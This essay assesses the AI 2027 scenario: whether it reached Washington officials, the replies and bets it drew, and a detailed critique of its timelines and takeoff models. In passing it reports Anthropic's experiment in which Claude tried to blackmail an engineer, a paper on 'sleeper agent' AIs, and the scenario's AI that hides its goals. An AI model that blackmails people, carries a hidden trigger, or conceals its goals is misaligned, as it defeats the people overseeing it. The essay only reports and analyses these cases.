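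Vance's answer doesn't show that AI 2027 influenced him. The members who vote to keep racing in the scenario have the same worry about China, but American politicians had been making that argument for years, and Vance could have given the same reply without reading Kokotajlo's work. He also feared a different outcome from the one in the race ending, where no government controls the AI and China's people die along with everyone else. Vance was describing a world in which AI serves China. He seems to have been thinking mainly about who would win, although one improvised sentence is weak evidence of his views.

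Some later accounts say Vance cited the scenario's warnings in conversations about international coordination on AI, but the interview doesn't support this. Douthat, not Vance, brought up a pause, and Vance didn't connect his answer to anything he had read or propose an agreement with China.

The interview is also the nearest thing to a response from the Trump administration. Vance was friendly in tone, but he expected much slower and milder economic change than AI 2027 forecasts.

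### Congress

Officials may come across a document, cite it in public, or change their minds or even a policy because of it. Vance's remark is good evidence that one very senior official came across AI 2027, and it is a loose sort of citation.

There is also evidence that the scenario reached congressional staffers. The AI Futures Project lists them among past participants in its tabletop exercise, along with journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The project has now run the exercise, which takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people, more than 30 times. It begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The group chose this moment because it was the last point in the story that felt anywhere close to a robust prediction. Most games end with superintelligence, and a few end with a third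 world war.

A staffer who has spent an afternoon in one of the games deciding what the president should do about a stolen AI has probably thought harder about the problem than someone who watched nine minutes of a film. But with 8 to 14 players each, 30 games have between 240 and 420 places, and the AI Futures Project doesn't say how many went to staffers or whom those staffers worked for.

A hearing in the House of Representatives suggests, but does not prove, that AI 2027 had reached elected members too. On 25 June 2025, less than three months after publication, the committee that deals with competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. One witness, Mark Beall (2025), told members that America was in two races with China, a familiar one for commercial dominance and an unprecedented one toward artificial superintelligence. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked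 whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent actor that the whole world would have to contend with. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that do their own research and development, which Beall called the red line that China must not cross. In Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote that such awareness "would have been unthinkable just months ago".

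All of this could have come from AI 2027, whose main plot elements are a race with China, a loss of control, and AIs that build better AIs. But neither Hashim's account nor *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a much longer, member-by-member account of the session by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, mentions the scenario. Mowshowitz had read a draft of AI 2027 and would probably have noticed a reference to it, although he was working from a video and not a full transcript.

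The two accounts do show what the members drew on. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, and about a paper on "sleeper agents", AIs that behave normally for months before doing something harmful. When Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, tried to reassure him, Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better". Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip of a rogue AI army and quoted an OpenAI scientist who had talked of building a bunker before releasing AGI. The Chinese company DeepSeek came up repeatedly.

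Clark also told the committee that "powerful AI" could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027, so members could have got the 2027 date from a leading AI company's sworn testimony that same day. People have been writing about AIs that improve themselves since the 1960s. Because members could have picked up these ideas in so many other places, the resemblance is weak evidence that AI 2027 influenced them.

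Vance's remark is the clearest case so far of a US official talking about AI 2027 in public. Someone in Congress has probably cited it by name, and a complete search of hearings, speeches and letters might well find examples.

### Opinion and policy

Showing that AI 2027 changed an official's mind would require knowing what the official thought before and after reading it, and having some reason to attribute the change to the reading. Vance gave no hint that it had influenced him. The most suggestive evidence is an anecdote in 80,000 Hours' retrospective, in which someone who had been interviewing "important people" reported that AI 2027 was the one thing that had cut through. The anecdote is second-hand and anonymous, and it comes from an organisation that was pleased with its own film about AI 2027. It may be true, and it fits with the scenario's popularity elsewhere, but it is weak evidence.

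Lifland told Filan his impression was that many people in the wider public had updated in the right direction, toward thinking that AGI could come quickly. He is in a good position to notice, since people write to him about it, but he is more likely to hear from readers the scenario impressed than from those who stopped reading.

Influence on policy is even harder to show, partly because AI 2027 deliberately makes no recommendations. It therefore contains no bill, rule or treaty text that a researcher could look for in later legislation. If a staffer read it, became alarmed, and spent the next year pushing for tighter security at AI companies, the scenario would have had an effect without leaving a trace in the record. But someone who wanted to could also credit it with almost any later move on AI security or chips.

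The authors have been careful about claiming influence on officials. When Max Harms, who wrote MIRI's critique, doubted that the Trump administration would have basically sane AI policy, Kokotajlo and colleagues pointed to its recent decision to stop China from buying Nvidia's H20 AI chip. They took this as a sign that the administration was "not totally immune" to advice from smart people, but didn't suggest that the advice had been theirs.

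At the June hearing, Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to follow human values and obey the laws that apply to people. Mowshowitz agreed that this was common sense but noted that nobody knows how to do it. That difficulty also drives the plot of AI 2027, but Krishnamoorthi didn't cite the scenario, and his bill was not yet policy. Meanwhile, Transformer reported that Congress seemed poised to ban the states from regulating AI for a decade, which Hashim thought showed a lack of awareness. If AI 2027 was changing minds in Washington that summer, it wasn't yet changing them in a consistent direction.

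AI 2027's influence is a little easier to trace among professional policy writers. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels wrote its own scenarios of advanced AI for a European audience. It consulted a panel of outside experts and sought informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including AI 2027. This shows that the two groups were in contact, but not what CFG changed as a result. In 2026, Lawfare invited Kokotajlo back to discuss AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's later scenario, which does recommend a policy.

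There is solid evidence that officials encountered AI 2027 but little evidence that they cited it, and any further claim of influence rests almost entirely on inference. This is a weak basis for saying that AI 2027 shaped American policy. However, the record would probably look much the same if the scenario had quietly influenced a few dozen people in relevant jobs, because officials rarely explain in public where they got their ideas.

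### The replies the authors wanted

Lifland told Filan that the attention was well above his median expectation, perhaps around his 90th percentile. He was pleased that most of it was positive, and that some people who thought the scenario was wrong still called it worth reading. He thinks the scenario is bringing newcomers into AI safety, probably with a clearer idea of what could go wrong than if they had come by another route. He had not expected so many people to focus on the year in the title.

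Lifland was disappointed by the lack of good work that built on AI 2027, especially given how many people had read it. The AI Futures Project had pointed to three existing scenarios, including *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, as examples of the standard it wanted for its $2,500 prize. People sent in alternatives, but he said "they weren't as exciting as we'd hoped".

One of the first alternative scenarios was *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, by a writer called Yitzi. In it, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests slow the growth of computing power, delaying the intelligence explosion until the next decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues welcomed the scenario and said it could happen. They said such shocks were part of the reason their median date was later than their most likely one. If each of the three shocks has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance of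 at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and the chance of all three, as in Yitzi's scenario, is under 3%.

Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) wrote *A medium scenario* in answer to the group's call, and their disagreement was more fundamental. In their scenario, AIs reach the level of a very able person and then stop improving, because higher intelligence needs more computing power than anyone can supply. AI never becomes superintelligent or takes over, but it still does most of the work, and people drift into a comfortable, pointless life of machine-made entertainment so addictive that human endeavour more or less ends. They were nearly certain that AI would have large effects within five to ten years, even if it fell short of superintelligence, though they expected to be wrong about the details.

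The blogger titotal, who later became one of the best-known critics of the group's calculations, went further in this direction. In *Slopworld 2035*, the AI is mediocre, but companies and governments replace experts with it anyway because it is cheap and good at sounding right, and society slowly breaks down. titotal argued that this scenario requires much less capable technology than other AI disasters, since the AI "just has to be smart enough to fool people". It could also happen with a well-intentioned AI, which makes alignment, the central question in AI 2027, largely irrelevant. titotal wrote the story partly as entertainment and partly as "pushback to the other scary stories going around", not as a forecast, and very much doubted that things would get so bad.

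These are real disagreements, and the one about whether intelligence hits a ceiling is the kind the authors had hoped to draw out. None of the three replies comes with anything like the five supplements, but AI 2027 took several people more than a year, and a $2,500 prize would pay for a week or two of similar work. The prize was more likely to attract essays from people who already had something to say than a rival piece of research.

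The offer to bet attracted more interest, but many of the proposals were about whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, and the group didn't want to keep making the same bet. It agreed to two bets in the first weeks. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post, as judged in April 2028. He collects $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong. The judges will come from a list that includes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the three best AIs at the time. Kulveit comes out ahead on average if the chance that AI 2027 proves at least as accurate as the earlier post is below one in nine. The group complained in its announcement that "we're basically giving money away to Jan".

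## How did the authors arrive at 2027, and was the calculation sound?

The team chose 2027 before building its quantitative model, so the date didn't come from the model, though the model can help a reader judge whether the date was reasonable. The modelling also led at least one author to expect AGI sooner. Lifland told Filan that his median for AGI was in the mid-2030s a year before publication and around 2031 after he had done the modelling.

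The timelines model covers only the first half of the argument, how long it will take an AI company to develop a superhuman coder. A separate supplement covers what happens after that.

### Measuring AI in human hours

The main evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) proposed judging an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person 3 seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes a person 8 hours.

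Kwa and colleagues timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. For 21 tasks they had to estimate. They then had each AI try each task about eight times. The AIs nearly always succeeded at tasks that take people a few seconds and usually failed at those that take many hours, so the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each AI's results:

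chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the AI has a 50% chance of success. The AI's time horizon, h, is measured in human working time, and the AI itself usually takes much less time.

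GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Between them the horizon doubled about every seven months. An ordinary benchmark can't compare two models with such different abilities, because a test hard enough to challenge o3 would be hopeless for GPT-2. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a critical reanalysis of METR's data, identifies using an outside scale, human time, as the key idea.

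A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, so Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons at 80%. These were 4 to 6 times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that AI takes about 14 months to progress from a 50% success rate to an 80% success rate on tasks of the same length.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledged the weaknesses in their study. Their tasks mostly come with automatic scoring and don't involve other people, limited resources or a changing environment. AIs did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them just as fast. The human times also depend heavily on who does the task. On real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Adding simple comments to ten files took the maintainers under five minutes and a contractor more than an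 hour and a half, and the AIs failed at it in all 30 attempts.

For these reasons Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of the trend more than any single horizon. The slope also matters more for forecasting. They calculated that AI would become able to do month-long tasks about seven months later if its true horizon were half what they had measured, but almost five years later if horizons took twice as long to double.

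### From 15 minutes to ten years

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) extended METR's trend to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. To meet their demanding definition, an AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer it employs, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The AI doesn't have to be good at deciding which experiments to run.

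Their simulation drew most of its inputs at random from ranges, calculated an arrival date, and repeated this thousands of times. The ranges in the table are 80% intervals.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| AI's 80% horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
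| Chance that every doubling takes equally long | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each takes 10% more | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Companies' lead over their public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

The 15 minutes is the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The 4.5-month doubling time is a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and the 3.5 months that Lifland and Jurkovic estimated from the few models released since 2024.

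The horizons in the third row are in working time, so ten years means 20,000 hours. Lifland thought that an AI able to do six months of real work could probably automate coding. He raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones, and because the people METR timed were neither the best in the world nor familiar with the code. Jurkovic pointed out that those people had a horizon of only about 90 minutes when scored the same way as AIs, so an AI might overtake human programmers much sooner. METR thinks the 90 minutes is artificially low because its payment scheme encouraged people to give up early. The two forecasters' estimates of the horizon required therefore differed by a factor of about 80.

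A simplified version of the calculation starts with Lifland's ten years, leaves out the last two rows, and assumes that AI gives its own developers no help. Ten years of work is 20,000 hours, which is 80,000 times 15 minutes, or 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months each, the doublings take 73 months, from April 2025 to May 2031.

Now let each doubling take 10% less time than the one before, so that the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. If T is the first doubling time and n the number of doublings, the total is

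T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

Suppose the length of tasks AI can complete first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The required 16.3 doublings then take about 37 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Without the 10% reduction, they would take about 73 months.

As n grows, the formula's 0.9ⁿ term shrinks towards zero, so the total can never exceed T/0.1, which is 45 months. The curve therefore reaches infinity in January 2029, and all the doublings a superhuman coder needs would happen before then, however many that is.

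| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months at a constant rate | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 9.9 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |
| 1 trillion years | 52.8 | 238 | 44.8 |

Lifland and Jurkovic disagree 80-fold about how good an AI has to be to replace programmers, but on the accelerating curve their disagreement changes the forecast by only eight months. This makes the forecast look robust to a question nobody can answer well, though the uncertainty now lies in the choice of curve.

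### AI that speeds up its own development

The model then adds the feedback that drives the plot of AI 2027, in which AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic represent this speedup with the AI R&D progress multiplier. In their simulation it starts at about 1.1 and rises, by the time a superhuman coder arrives, to 8.5 in Lifland's version and 5.5 in Jurkovic's. The multiplier applies only to the half of AI progress that comes from algorithms, so a multiplier of 8.5 makes overall progress (8.5 + 1)/2, or 4.75, times as fast.

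In the simulation, a day at first produces slightly more than a day's progress at the 2024 pace, and the amount grows until the AI reaches the threshold. Lifland's median run needed about 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The feedback compresses this to about 31 calendar months under the formula in the published code. This compression is most of the reason his median from this method was August 2027, even though he gave the accelerating curve less than half the probability.

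### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on a second method, which he and Jurkovic called benchmarks and gaps. An AI could have a long time horizon on METR's tidy tasks and still be unable to do an engineer's job, so they tried to list what else it would need.

Lifland and Jurkovic began with RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that METR had also given to human experts. On the five problems they used, the median expert scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI, with several attempts at each problem, scored about 0.6. They counted the benchmark as mastered at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average. They fitted a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to the record AI scores, and it crossed 1.5 in 2026. They then estimated how long AI would need, at the 2024 pace of progress, to close each remaining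 gap. Forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates.

| Gap after mastering RE-Bench (median, in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several linked projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
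| Enough speed and low enough cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The simulation added up the gaps and applied the same feedback from AI research. Only some of the numbers were based on data. For the gap about vague instructions, Lifland multiplied three guessed ranges with the help of a chatbot and wrote of the answer, "this seems roughly right so I'll go with that". He was candid about this, but it shows how much of the method was guesswork. FutureSearch's forecasters gave longer estimates for every gap except the first, for a total of about 75 months compared with Lifland's 43.

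The list may also be too short. *Comments on AI 2027* considers the objection that forecasts of this type have a bad record because people discover more gaps once AI has crossed the ones they knew about. It replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding, but concedes that people once thought mastering chess would require general intelligence. The last row of the table allows 5.5 months for such surprises, but nobody can check whether that is enough.

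The RE-Bench curve contributed much less than the method's name suggests. The simulation didn't use it, and instead used dates the forecasters had chosen, which for Lifland meant an 80% range from September 2025 to January 2031. He said the curve had informed his estimate, but he had also guessed that it would flatten out at a score of about 2. The curve's forecast depends heavily on that guess, because if scores had levelled off at 1.4, they would never have reached 1.5.

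Both methods left out wars, regulation and other outside events, so each forecaster finished with an overall judgement.

| Median date for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | August 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch's forecasters explained that they had added about a year because governments might intervene and leading companies might stumble or not make coding AI their top priority. The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 in the story, but these forecasters' overall medians were all later than 2027.

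### titotal's objections to the curve

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, went through the 300 or so lines of code and, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected less to the authors' numbers than to the structure of the model. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out. Late in 2025 he and his colleagues published a long reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

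titotal's main target was the accelerating curve. "Superexponential" only means faster than exponential, and there are infinitely many such curves. Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen one without explaining why each doubling should take 10% less time and not some other figure. The choice matters a great deal. In the worked example above, 5% would give 51 months and 15% would give 28. Lifland later told Filan that the original setting was crude, and that they had picked it because it seemed roughly reasonable.

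The April forecast gave some reasons to expect acceleration in general. One was that horizons had grown faster since 2024, but titotal replied that this could equally be a new constant rate or a one-off gain from training AIs to act as agents. The authors agreed that the faster growth was weak evidence. The forecast also argued that companies now release models sooner after training them. The authors withdrew this argument after titotal showed that it counts against acceleration, since shorter delays make progress look faster than it is.

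Lifland and Jurkovic had a better argument based on skills. They thought that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be half as hard as going from hour-long to week-long ones. This matches their curve, since each step is about six doublings and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. titotal suspected the opposite for language models, because they learn from examples, and the internet has many tutorials for short jobs but very few records of year-long ones. The authors answered that long tasks all draw on the same few abilities, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. An AI that improves at these would therefore get better at every long task at once, they said, while short tasks depend on many unrelated bits of knowledge. Neither side had data on tasks close to a year long.

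The authors' main defence was that horizons must eventually become infinite. In April they had mentioned this only in a footnote, and doubted it. titotal found the idea absurd, since a person would need forever to finish a task with an infinite horizon. The authors replied that horizons are measured relative to humans, so an AI with an infinite 80% horizon only has to succeed at least 80% of the time at tasks people can do, however long those tasks take them. An AI much better than people at everything would presumably manage that. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, horizons must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. Kwa and colleagues had made the same argument in their paper.

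Lifland supported this with a thought experiment about human programmers working at 100 times normal speed. Suppose an ordinary programmer has a 2% chance of finishing a very long task in the time allowed. A sped-up programmer could make 100 attempts in that time. If the attempts are independent and the programmer can recognise a success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

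If superhuman AI is possible, this is a good argument that horizon growth eventually accelerates, but it doesn't establish when. Horizons could grow at a constant rate until they reached a year and only then accelerate, and the argument would still hold. Lifland suspects that the acceleration becomes substantial somewhere between tasks of weeks and tasks of months. When he estimated the difficulty of various jumps without looking at what his estimates implied for the model, they implied that each doubling would take about 7% less time than the one before between hours and weeks, and about 30% less between weeks and years. By his own estimates, the model's curve accelerated too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He and his colleagues still concluded that they should have given acceleration a probability of more than 45%.

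titotal also pointed out that the date of infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user had changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. This sounds damning, but the authors had a reasonable answer. If doublings get faster as horizons grow, they must be slower when horizons are tiny, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the first doubling too. Extending the curve backwards by their rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling and more than 160 years to reach infinity. The Reddit user's experiment is therefore not a fair test of the theory. It does show how much rests on the doubling time that the modeller enters for the present day.

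### Missing uncertainty and a poor fit to the past

titotal complained that the model treated two important numbers as certain. The starting horizon was exactly 15 minutes in every run, despite wide error bars in METR's data, and the 10% was always 10%. The authors said that uncertainty about the starting point would make little difference. They were probably right, because an error of a factor of two is only one doubling, or 4.5 months at most. Fixing the 10% was a more serious omission. Lifland had already corrected it in an update in May, and it moved his median by only a month. But a median can hide a lot, and anyone who sets the figure at 5% will get a very different date.

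The estimate of the present doubling time was also weak. titotal thought the authors should have estimated the long-run rate instead of the current one. By the time they replied, the authors had raised their estimate from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. That implies a doubling time of about seven months counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, but only a little over five counting from the forecasting model's publication in April. The simulations started in April, so they treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the state of the art on that date, though it was already several weeks old.

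When titotal ran the forecasting formula backwards, it also gave implausible results. With Jurkovic's median settings, the accelerating curve missed METR's past measurements badly. The constant-rate curve was closer, but it too was not exponential over time once the feedback from AI research was included. Worse, the progress multiplier was about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI tools had been slowing research down, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that they sped it up by 3% to 30%.

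The authors traced the problem to a bug. Lifland had meant only the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the multiplier was therefore 3.06 instead of 1.87. A run that needs 60 months of progress takes about 31 calendar months with the bug and 39 without it. The authors found that fixing the bug in the full model made Lifland's median nine months later.

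The correction also stopped the multiplier from falling below 1 in the past, and the accelerating curve now fitted METR's measurements much better. The authors admitted that this was largely luck, because they hadn't checked the fit before publishing and would have found the bug if they had. They also argued that a good fit to the past shouldn't count for too much, since METR's trend has few points and combines three sets of tasks with different properties. That is fair, but if the past data are too thin to rule out their curve, they can't support it either. The authors accept that they rely mainly on the conceptual arguments.

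### Six curves through the same points

titotal made this problem vivid by fitting two accelerating curves to METR's data. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they fitted about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and worked out when they would reach the two authors' thresholds.

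| Story behind the curve | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues at a constant rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
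| Growth levels off at a horizon of about ten hours | Never | Never |

titotal didn't endorse any of these, and didn't think them equally likely. Some of them require the forecaster to ignore part of the data. But the data alone can't choose between a superhuman coder in 2026 and one in 2035. METR had only 11 models to plot, and titotal counted nine adjustable parameters in the simpler of the two methods. With so many parameters and so few points, a modeller can get almost any date and may not notice which assumption produced it.

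The authors agreed with nearly all of this and said the passage would have fit on their own blog. They defended the extra parameters, saying they would otherwise have had to adjust for the same factors by intuition, where readers couldn't see the adjustments. They and titotal disagreed mainly about what to do next. titotal wrote that a physicist expects a model to have strong conceptual support or a good record against data before anyone uses it to make decisions, and that this model had neither. titotal declined to offer an alternative and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

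The authors replied that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over decades. The right choice depends on when AGI arrives, and ignoring that question amounts to assuming that AGI is far away. A plan that holds up under extreme uncertainty has to work whether AGI comes soon or late.

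Lifland is right that people can't avoid having some view, and an explicit model let titotal find a nine-month error that would have gone unnoticed in an intuitive guess. But his argument only supports making some estimate. It doesn't show that this simulation was better than METR's trend line with wide error bars, which has fewer steps where a mistake could go unnoticed. A detailed model can also make its author's opinion look like a measurement, and in December 2025 the authors added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They also conceded that the RE-Bench step had little point and dropped it from the replacement model.

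### How far the corrections moved the date

titotal wasn't the first to find serious problems. Peter Johnson, who never wrote a long post about it, had sent comments soon after publication that led Lifland to revise the model in May 2025. The largest change concerned diminishing returns. The original model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, algorithms would improve twice as fast. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so the same effort achieves less later on. As Lifland explained to Filan, an AI that was a million times more productive would still make little progress if algorithms were already near their limit. The revised model assumed that each doubling of all the research effort so far brings the same amount of progress. This alone added 13 months to the median from the time-horizon method.

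Another change replaced the fixed 45% chance of acceleration with one that rises as horizons get longer. It added five months, and titotal liked it even less than the original. About 90% of the simulated futures now eventually accelerated, but many did so abruptly after a period of steady growth, and titotal saw no reason for that pattern.

| Lifland's time-horizon method | Median date for a superhuman coder |
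|---|---|
| As published, April 2025 | August 2027 |
| After the changes Johnson prompted, May 2025 | February 2029 |
| After the bug titotal found as well | November 2029 |

The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The benchmarks-and-gaps forecast also moved, from December 2028 to March 2030, after the May changes. The group paid Johnson and titotal $500 each.

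The authors called corrections of this size normal in a young field, citing Tom Davidson's well-regarded earlier model of AI takeoff, whose median moved from about 2040 to about 2030 when someone corrected a few inputs. They also stressed that 30% is still a lot, which is true if one accepts the inputs. But a shift of 27 months is nearly as long as the period the model had forecast, from April 2025 to August 2027. A calculation that can move so far once outsiders check it could support the claim that 2027 was possible, but not that it was more likely than 2029 or 2030.

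Filan asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could fit a curve to the same data that reached infinity in 2045 instead of 2027, and be just as justified. Lifland didn't dispute this. He called it "an unavoidable problem currently with timelines forecasting" and said it would remain one until forecasters found a trend that most of them would extend the same way. He thought METR's trend had come closer than any before it, but by the time of the interview the best AIs could do nearly all of METR's tasks, and nobody had an obvious replacement.

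## Would events after automated coding unfold as the story assumes?

A reader can accept that AI will automate coding, in 2027 or later, and still reject most of the plot of AI 2027. The story assumes that after the superhuman coder arrives, AI research speeds up so much that superintelligence follows within about a year, with factories and robots soon after. It also assumes that training produces an AI that hides its goals and can defeat everyone else, and that the United States and China are so closely matched that neither dares to stop.

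### A century of research in a year

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and asked how long superintelligence would then take if the company got no more computing power for training. They placed two milestones in between. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including deciding which experiments to run. It works 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. The second is a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the company's median researcher, measured in doublings of skill.

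For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many years the company's staff would need to complete it without AI help, and the AI R&D progress multiplier at its start and end.

| Stage | Years for humans alone (80% interval) | Multiplier | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 |
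| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |

In the first stage, four years of human work would take 0.8 years if the multiplier stayed at 5, and 0.16 years if it were 25 throughout. The model has it rise exponentially as the work proceeds. If humans alone would need H years and the multiplier rises from a to b, the stage takes

H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

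years. With H = 4, a = 5 and b = 25, that is about 0.4 years, or just under five months. The simulation's median is slightly lower because Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a Superhuman AI Researcher. The same formula reproduces the other two figures in the last column.

Across all the stages, AI does 118 years of human research in about nine months. The full simulation has a median of about 13 months, which puts superintelligence in April 2028, four months later than in the story. But its 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100, a range wide enough to include almost no takeoff.

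The human-only years are the least certain numbers, and Lifland told Filan that the difficulty of estimating them was probably the method's biggest weakness. For the second stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it takes ten years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to match the best. That step increases the total by half, from 10 to 15 years. A further gain in skill twice as large increases the total by half two more times, to about 34 years, so it takes 19 years. If going from the median researcher to the best took ten years instead of five, the same rule would give 60 years instead of 19.

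### Amdahl's law and scarce computing power

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much anyone can gain by speeding up only part of a job. If a fraction f of the work stays at human speed and AI does the rest s times faster, the total speed-up is

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Suppose that collecting data from people takes up 10% of the time spent on AI research, and AI does everything else 100 times faster. Research then goes 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2, times as fast. Even if AI did the other 90% instantly, research would go only 10 times as fast, and the 118 years of research would take about 12 years.

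Kokotajlo and Lifland accept much of this for the superhuman coder. They think it would write code about 100 times faster but speed up research only fivefold, because experiments would still take time to run and humans would still choose them. They got the fivefold figure by multiplying guesses about separate effects. For example, they guess that the company might work 1.5 to 3 times faster if it could use all its computer chips for the most urgent project, and 1.2 to 2 times faster if bugs were caught before they ruined an experiment.

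For the later stages, they answer instead that Amdahl's law is applied to the time today's tasks take, but a better researcher also picks better tasks. If each experiment takes five days to choose and five to run, an AI that chooses instantly makes research twice as fast. If the company also learns three times as much from each experiment, research goes six times as fast, even though each experiment still takes five days to run.

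That is a good reply to Amdahl's law, but it makes the takeoff depend on how far an AI's judgement about experiments, or "research taste", can exceed a human's. The evidence on that is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster their company would go if everyone were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, with about 3.25 times coming from taste. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, and 3.25² is about 10, so the multiplier goes from 25 to 250. Beyond that, they assume at least a thousandfold room for improvement above the best humans, though they compare themselves to a caveman who has waded into the sea and wonders how deep it gets.

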